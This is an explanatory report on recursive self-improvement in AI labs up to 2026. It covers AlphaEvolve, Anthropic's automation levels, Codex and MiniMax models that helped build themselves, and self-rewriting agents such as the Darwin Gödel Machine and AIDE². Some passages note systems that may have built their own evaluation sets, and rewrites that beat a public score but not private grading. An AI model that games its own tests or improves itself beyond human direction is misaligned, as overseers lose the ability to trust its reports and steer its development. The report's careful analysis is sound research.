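# Self-improving AI systems inside labs: what public demonstrations through 2026 show and what they do not

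## What would it mean for AI systems to improve themselves?

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems building better successors, which in turn are better at building theirs. In "full" RSI, this happens without human direction. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it interested mainly mathematicians and philosophers. In 2026, companies began measuring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now publish figures on how much of their AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new models, from choosing ideas to running the training) they delegate to their existing models. These figures are easy to overinterpret, partly because people mean different things by self-improvement.

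### From Good's argument to the labs' definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be better still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In the 2000s and 2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the idea a central worry of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how mainstream researchers returned to the idea with the rise of large language models and AI-assisted coding.

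The speed of an intelligence explosion is a separate question. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the possibility of hyperbolic growth. A quantity growing exponentially doubles at fixed intervals, say every twelve months, whereas in hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. In the simplest case the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can sustain this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption" and note that frictions usually bend such curves into an S shape long before the limit. They say it is unknown where those frictions would set in for AI research.

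Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more strictly than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says Anthropic has not reached that point. OpenAI treats RSI more as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mentions both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the post does not expand the acronym, and he describes RSI as AI systems that "help train their successors". RSI has plainly begun by Willison's definition, but neither company claims to have achieved it by Anthropic's.

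OpenAI's intermediate goals are more concrete. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

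Anthropic's definition and OpenAI's goals concern who does the work, whereas Good's explosion concerned speed. A fully automated lab might progress slowly if it were short of computing power, and a lab might progress fast while people with very good tools still did the work. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before full automation.

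### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, consists mainly of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In pre-training, a program has the model predict the next piece of text across a vast number of documents and slightly adjusts the weights after each error. In post-training, developers train the model further, for instance with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

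Those stages are a poor guide to the work involved, because a job such as writing experiment code appears in all of them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore sorts the work by type in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of filtering training text would make the next model better at physics.

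Someone must first *decide* whether an idea deserves staff and computing time. An AI system can collect earlier results or rank the candidates, though high-level planning was still a very small share of what OpenAI's research agents wrote as of August 2026. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps using tools, such as running code. The next step is to *design* an experiment with a comparison and a measure of success. An AI can propose hypotheses and draft the specification. The team must then *build* the code and datasets. Coding agents can write the code, such as a filter, and a model can also generate or grade the training text.

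To *run* the experiment, staff train test models, watch for faults and keep the hardware working. This phase also includes keeping finished models available to the public. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the one debugging setting responsible. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. An AI can then help *analyze* the results by checking whether the filter or some accident explains the gain, and help *communicate* them in a report. Someone uses the report to decide whether to scale the method up, and that decision starts the next round. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can limit the whole loop.

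Which part of the system the AI improves matters as much as where it enters the process. The quickest thing to change is the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes and use the new version at once, but the model inside stays the same. Better training code and infrastructure make models cheaper or faster to produce, but they don't change existing models, and a successor benefits only if the lab uses the savings to build one. Good's argument is most naturally read as being about the weights, since they hold most of what a model can do. An AI can influence a successor's weights by writing or selecting its training data, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening already. Each such change requires a training run, which is slow and expensive for a frontier model.

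Epoch also rates how far AI has taken over each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale and calls the steps automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with one job.

| Level | What the AI does | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer reads the graphs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal help, such as lookups | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
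| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts while a human drives and reviews everything | The AI writes a script that plots the errors |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | The AI investigates a crash step by step with the engineer, who picks the fix |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves | The AI watches the run, diagnoses faults and prepares repairs for approval |
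| AL5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | The AI keeps the run healthy with nobody on call |

Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The step up to AL5, the top level, is also large. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic takes AL5 to require that the AI notice a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution. In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 and none at AL5.

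### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of self-improving AI often conflate three claims. The weakest is that AI assists AI research. A stronger one is that better AI gives better assistance, so progress in models helps produce better models. The strongest is that each generation speeds up the development of the next, so the pace keeps rising without any outside push.

In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, though this is one person's guess. Epoch's list counts keeping models available to users as AI R&D, so the fixes are direct evidence that AI assists with AI R&D.

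This episode is not evidence that better AI gives better assistance, because Anthropic reports no comparison in which an older Claude attempted the same bugs with the same tools and access. It also provides little evidence about self-sustaining acceleration. Fewer API errors please customers but don't obviously speed up development of the next Claude, and a thousandfold reduction in this class of error leaves little for the next model to fix. Anthropic lists the episode among work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", which means the four years were not cut from anyone's schedule.

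Evidence for the strongest claim, that AI improvement has become a self-sustaining loop, would have to cover several generations of systems. A lab could double its pace once and then stay there, whereas a self-sustaining loop requires each gain to produce enough further gain to keep the acceleration going. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that the existing evidence was insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI R&D, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

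### Amdahl's law

Even very strong assistance can leave the whole process only somewhat faster. The standard way to express this comes from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job's original time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, and the rest is unchanged, then the whole job becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a project of ten weeks, six of them coding and four of them choosing the question, waiting for training runs and reviewing. AI makes the coding ten times faster. Then p = 0.6, s = 10, and S = 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. The coding shrinks to three days of a five-day week and the project still takes 4.6 weeks. If coding took no time at all, S would reach only 2.5.

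If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work without limit, the overall gain is at most 1/(1 − *p*). That is tenfold when *p* is 90% and a hundredfold when it is 99%. The last few percent therefore make a large difference, and they may well be the parts that AI does worst, such as judging which results to trust. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described hypotheses as quick to form and implementation as slow, which would make *p* large, but they called both crucial. Anthropic says it has already seen this effect, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as much more code moves through the company.

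The formula assumes that the list of work stays fixed, but people change how they work when code suddenly becomes easy to produce. For example, they may run more experiments and think less about each, which changes *p*.

### Measuring models, people and labs

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of what agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 50% and 80% horizons are two points on that curve. The two can differ widely. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported horizons for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

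A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and a model may finish them much sooner. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, where success is easy to check. Epoch objects that much of research is different, because someone may have to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model to give a broader picture. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, counted 37 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in May 2026, and Epoch has since added more. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a common scale, so it can rank models that haven't all taken the same tests. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, built largely on internal benchmarks.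 In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne notes that AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's because the internal and public data are only weakly linked.

An index like this can show whether a lab is speeding up. The lab's acceleration is the number of points its models gain per year now divided by the number they gained per year before. Acceleration differs from uplift, which is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic includes both. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, while its AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

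METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence and warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that an individual's gain is not the same as a company's acceleration. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference. The baselines also differ, since uplift compares people today with the same people without AI, while acceleration compares today with a past in which they already had some AI help. Acceleration can also come from more chips, more staff or a lucky idea. The relevant measure for RSI is AI-attributable acceleration, the part that would vanish if the lab's staff had no AI help. It has to be estimated because no lab runs an identical operation without AI for comparison.

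## How have AI systems improved the code and hardware that train them?

AI's effect on a single piece of training code is easier to measure than its effect on a whole lab, because engineers can time the code before and after an AI changes it. Such changes are therefore some of the most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI development. The best-documented examples come from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and has used on the software and chips behind its Gemini models.

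### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by a kind of selective breeding. An engineer first writes a working version of the program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. From there the loop, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, runs without a person:

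1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, with their scores and any background material the engineer has supplied.
3. A language model replies with an edit, written as blocks of code to find and blocks to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the resulting child program.
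5. If the child is promising, it goes into the database with its score and may become a parent in its turn.

The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to supply many proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. The system runs easy tests first so that it wastes little computing on bad candidates, though a full evaluation can take around 100 compute-hours. The database keeps some varied candidates as well as the top scorers, since a search that built only on the current best would tend to get stuck.

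AlphaEvolve's reliability comes mostly from its evaluator. Language models often propose wrong changes, but the evaluator gives these low scores and AlphaEvolve discards them. This limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a program can grade the answer.

Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on the problem of multiplying matrices in fewer steps. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of from earlier successes, and when a single small model replaced the mix of models. So a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve, at least on this problem. If AlphaEvolve also makes Gemini better or cheaper to build, then each system improves the other, and the question becomes how much AlphaEvolve helps Gemini.

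### What it did for Gemini

In the clearest example, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices, which training does constantly. It cuts large matrices into tiles so that the chip spends less time moving data, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the hardware. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule and timed each version on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The kernel still computed the same product because only the tiling changed.

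Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve optimized a new rule on half of them, and the other half was used to check that the rule worked on shapes outside the first half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the same figures in its announcement.

Amdahl's law connects them. Call the kernel's original share of training time *f*. If everything else stayed the same, then

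(1 − f) + f/1.23 = 0.99, so f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

A 23% kernel speedup that cut Gemini's training time by 1% implies that the kernel took about 5% of that time. (If "23%" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%.) The published 1% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the share between roughly 3% and 8%. Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%.

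Cutting 1% from the computing used in a frontier training run saves a lot of money, but it is a small technical advance. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, perhaps more. At that rate, the field achieves a 1% reduction roughly every three days.

The labor saved may matter more than the 1%, because engineers have to retune kernels for new hardware. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments. The announcement says it replaced weeks of engineering, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

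### The rest of Google's stack

AlphaEvolve's data-center result affects far more machines. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines, and it can strand capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Write *c* for the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and *m* for the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

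−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers high scores. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The last two are at their best when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule also favors machines where the job would use up both resources evenly, which leaves less stranded.

Google tested the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across its whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. This is good evidence, since the gain appeared in production as well as in the test. Its relevance to AI development is less clear, because the fleet also serves Google's other businesses and the paper doesn't report how much of the recovered capacity goes to training models.

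AlphaEvolve made one widely used implementation of attention 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code, which engineers normally leave alone. Attention is the core operation of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. AlphaEvolve also sped up the steps just before and after attention by 15%. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. These gains were for a single configuration of a model that Google runs for users on GPUs, so the direct benefit was cheaper service rather than faster training.

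The chip result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe. However, design tools used later in the process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might well have been identical without AlphaEvolve.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

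A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described much wider use. The system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and in two days it found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken months of intensive human work. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit it proposed had gone into the next TPU. The company doesn't say how much area, power or time this circuit saves. It also doesn't update the 1% figure for Gemini, so the published numbers don't show whether AlphaEvolve's wider use sped up Gemini's development any more than before.

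Klarna, a payments company and one of the outside customers, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, a much larger gain than Google's 1%. A likely reason is that Google's code had less room for improvement, though Google DeepMind doesn't describe Klarna's starting point.

Other companies have built similar systems. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels that run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and take hours instead of weeks to develop. In *AVO* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 takes over the step of proposing changes to attention kernels. It can run commands, consult documentation and read performance measurements as it works. The developers adapted a general-purpose software agent to kernel work only by giving it a scoring function and reference material. A lab that improves its coding agent for customers can therefore also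 improve its kernel optimization with little extra work.

### Anthropic's training-code test

The Google results compare AI with human work but mostly don't compare one model with the next. Anthropic makes that comparison with every model release by giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

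In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up training code by an average of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x, and on this basis calls Claude superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment.

Anthropic also warns that the 52x figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Experts had already worked on the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, and the gain there was 1.23x on about a twentieth of the job.

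The comparison between models is more informative, as Anthropic says. The task stays the same while the model changes, unlike with the API fixes, and the newer model does far better. For this one kind of work, the result supports the claim that better AI gives better assistance.

I would be more careful about the human comparison.

Anthropic gives a figure for what people achieve in four to eight hours but not for what they would achieve in a week, and it doesn't report how long Claude worked or what its runs cost. Part of the rise may also come from training on similar tasks, since labs can use reinforcement learning on code optimization that is scored automatically. Scores here may therefore rise faster than general research ability.

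### Two models that "helped build themselves"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 5, 2026) called the company's new coding model the first that was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that early versions of the model helped staff work on later ones.

OpenAI reports that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and build applications that showed how the new model's behavior differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used it to adapt the scaffold and to find out why users were hitting odd bugs. During the launch, it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic rose and fell. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching rules to spot things like clarifying questions and unhappy replies, ran them over all the session logs, and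 wrote a report.

These are real contributions to AI R&D, mostly in running experiments and analyzing results. *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* notes that some other software companies already use such tools in similar ways, and calls headlines saying "Codex built itself" an overstatement. In OpenAI's account, people asked the questions throughout.

OpenAI says the result was a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but doesn't estimate the time saved, which can't be worked out from the new model's test scores. The model beat GPT‑5.2‑Codex by 77.3% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skills, but by only 56.8% to 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Either difference could come from more computing power, better data or people's ideas, and OpenAI doesn't separate these from Codex's help.

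The Chinese company MiniMax (2026) followed on March 18 with M2.7, which it called its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". That description covers two different activities. In the first, an agent assists the company's reinforcement learning team. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, launches and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes code. Researchers step in for critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow, but doesn't say whether that is a share of steps, working hours or something else.

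The second activity looks more like self-improvement. M2.7 worked without human involvement on a scaffold for programming tasks for more than 100 rounds. In each round it analyzed failures, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran evaluations, and then kept or reverted the change. It found better settings for how the model picks its words, wrote more specific working instructions, and added a check for when the agent was repeating the same steps. MiniMax reports a 30% performance improvement on internal evaluation sets.

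None of the changes MiniMax lists alters the model's weights. The 30% is also hard to interpret, because MiniMax doesn't say whether it measured the gain on tasks not used in the 100 rounds, a check Google made with its kernel. MiniMax also says its internal agent builds some evaluation sets. If the 30% figure relied on any of those, the system helped build the test of its own improvement.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

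Outsiders can't check any of this, since the logs and code belong to the companies. In March 2026, however, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project that the public can check. The idea is to give an agent a small but real language-model training setup and let it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026).

The project has three main files. The first prepares the data, and the agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes. techntrek (2026) notes that the agent also can't install new software or alter the evaluation.

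An ordinary coding agent such as Claude or Codex reads the instructions and the training code, makes a change, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then checks one score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't train on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits. Counting per byte keeps the comparison fair even if the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent keeps a change as the new starting point if it improves the score and reverts it otherwise. At five minutes per run, the agent can complete at most 96 experiments in an eight-hour night.

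The project's version history records each successful change separately, so a reader can see which lines the agent altered and how the score changed. According to the announcement quoted by Garry's List, the changes concern the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights after each error) and numerical settings. People have long tuned these by hand or with simpler automatic searches.

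Because the whole procedure is public, outsiders can also see its weaknesses. A five-minute limit favors changes that help early in training, and some of them may not help in a run lasting weeks. The agent also compares dozens of attempts on the same validation text. Training results vary slightly by chance, so some attempts will win by luck, and a careful user would rerun the winners before trusting them. The labs' private versions presumably have the same problems, but outsiders can't check them.

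When Claude or Codex spends a night improving a tiny model, the discoveries don't make the agent itself any better at research.

### Who sets the goal, and what comes back

These cases, except OpenAI's, have much the same structure. Someone sets a goal, a program scores each attempt, and people decide what to do with the highest-scoring one. Codex's work on its own training run was less structured, because no single score can measure whether a strange result has been understood, but staff still supplied the questions and judged the answers.

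Defining the goal can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. When Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve finished a job in days, that figure may not include this work. None of the cases shows an AI choosing to work on tile sizes rather than something else.

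Nobody has published a measurement of how much each improvement helps produce the next, either. Google's 1% is a saving in Gemini's training time, and faster training could in principle lead to a better AlphaEvolve, but that effect is unreported. If AlphaEvolve found a further 1% saving every month, training would take about 11% less time after a year, but progress would accelerate only if earlier savings made later ones larger or more frequent. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next generation of base models on what AlphaEvolve produces. They propose this as a next step and don't report having done it.

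Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that systems such as AlphaEvolve and autoresearch make the products of research more efficient, for example by speeding up training, but leave the efficiency of the research process unchanged.

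## Do agents that rewrite themselves keep getting better?

Several public experiments try to improve the agent itself. An agent edits a scaffold, a program tests the edited version, and the better versions go into the next round. The teams publish scores for many successive versions, and some also publish code and logs, so outsiders can follow these loops much more closely than anything inside a frontier lab. The agents get better at their tasks, sometimes by a lot, but it is much less clear that they also get better at improving themselves.

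### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal from the 2000s, was a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the rewrite was beneficial. For real software such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. It consists of a frozen language model (one whose weights never change), a tool for running commands, and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then works as follows:

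1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The top scorers may get a longer test.
5. Any child that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

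The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score *a*, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on its number of working children *n*. It is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight falls to 0.1, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on strong agents with few children but can still select weak ones. This helped, because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

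After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is expected because, as with autoresearch, some of the winning versions scored well partly by luck.

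The successful changes were sensible engineering. They let the agent view selected lines, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before another model chose the best one.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran several controls.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
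| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a control run where the starting agent made every edit, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't require the editing agent to improve. Letting the agents edit themselves added the other 11 points, which is substantial. The control run cost only about $10,000, and spending more on it might have narrowed the gap, but perhaps not by much, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that its gains tapered off quickly.

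### Better at the task or better at improving?

A rising curve doesn't show that a loop is compounding, because these plots usually track the best score so far, which can't fall and can rise even if the improver never changes. The useful comparison is whether generation *n* + 1, given the same starting point and access to the same resources as generation *n*, produces a larger improvement, or an equal one with fewer resources. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes essentially this criterion for recursive self-improvement, applied along a whole sequence of systems.

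The DGM's designers assumed that coding agents that rewrite themselves would keep getting better, because editing oneself is a coding task. Some indirect evidence supports this. About 51% of the DGM's child agents could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the starting agent made every edit.

Other systems suggest a looser link between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), was designed in response to this mismatch and judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Improvement also depends on the underlying model. In STOP, a 2024 system discussed in *Dalek* (2026), a program that improves other programs was given its own code to improve. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

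*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by people turns failures into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent has that procedure in its own code, so it can change how it improves itself as well as how it does its tasks. The team evolved hyperagents on two jobs, predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

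They then switched to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. They froze the part of each agent that makes the edits and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Their measure, imp@50, is the best new grader's test score minus the starting grader's.

The original improver had a median imp@50 of zero, as did improvers from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the first two jobs. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.630. When the team transferred only the improving part and started again from the original simple grader, the score was 0.620. This is good evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, at least compared with where they began.

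However, the original grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the 0.63 comes from fixing that. The evolved improvers had also developed useful methods, such as tracking scores across versions and keeping written notes. In one note, an improver recorded that the latest version had overcorrected and was accepting 94% of papers, and described how to fix this.

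The advantage shrank in a longer test, in which agents rewrote themselves for 200 rounds on the math job. Earlier experience gave agents a head start, but those with it finished at 0.640 and those without it at 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

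Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget, and tries one change to the code after another. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

The research agent's tasks cover machine-learning engineering, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and the design of scaffolds for other agents. The agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop grades it on private data and accepts a rewrite only if its average private grade beats the best so far. Private grading mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

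The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout. It started as AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. The outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, inside AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. AIDE-human was also the main baseline.

In eight days, AIDE-human proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above AIDE-human's 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, switches among five strategies for drafting solutions and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution so far. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more of the budget for experiments.

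Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks that it had not used for selection. The table gives mean scores with one standard error, and AIDE₄₇ is the version accepted at step 47.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather model (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
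| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The gains over AIDE₀ are real and extend well beyond the tasks used for selection, including to weather forecasting, which resembled none of them. The comparison with two years of human work is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents tie on FML-Bench, and AIDE-human does no better than the stripped-down agent on ALE-Bench.

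In this main run, though, AIDE-human, rather than the improved agents, proposed every rewrite, so the run resembles the DGM control in which the starting agent makes every edit.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They compared AIDE₄₇ with AIDE-human as the agent in charge of the outer loop. Both started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ approached its final level after roughly 20 steps, against roughly 40 for AIDE-human, which might mean that it needed less compute to reach a similar result. The team calls the result inconclusive because there were so few runs and they varied widely, and says that a definitive comparison would be prohibitively expensive.

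### How to read a plateau

AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none in the last 14 steps. A curve of the best result so far tends to flatten even when the search works as well as before, so the fast start and later slowdown on a graph don't necessarily mean that the search got worse.

Suppose every proposal were an independent draw from one fixed pool of possible agents. Count the starting agent as the first draw. The *k*th draw then has a 1/*k* chance of being the best so far, because each of the *k* draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of acceptances in 99 proposals is

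1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

About 3.5 of these acceptances would come in the first 49 proposals and 0.7 in the last 50. AIDE² had five and two, somewhat more than this simple model predicts. But the three full runs together accepted 13 rewrites, and the model predicts about 12.6 if all the runs had the same length. (Some proposals were too buggy to grade, which would lower the prediction a little.) The number of acceptances is therefore weak evidence that the rewrites build on one another. The failure of the last 14 proposals is equally weak evidence that the loop could no longer find improvements, because the model gives an 86% chance that all 14 would fail.

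The four benchmarks outside the selection process are more informative. The first 47 proposals, from AIDE₀ to AIDE₄₇, produced large gains on all four. The next 38, from AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅, had the same evaluation budget per proposal but clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. The later gains were smaller without a proportional drop in the evaluation they required, which is the opposite of what a compounding loop should produce.

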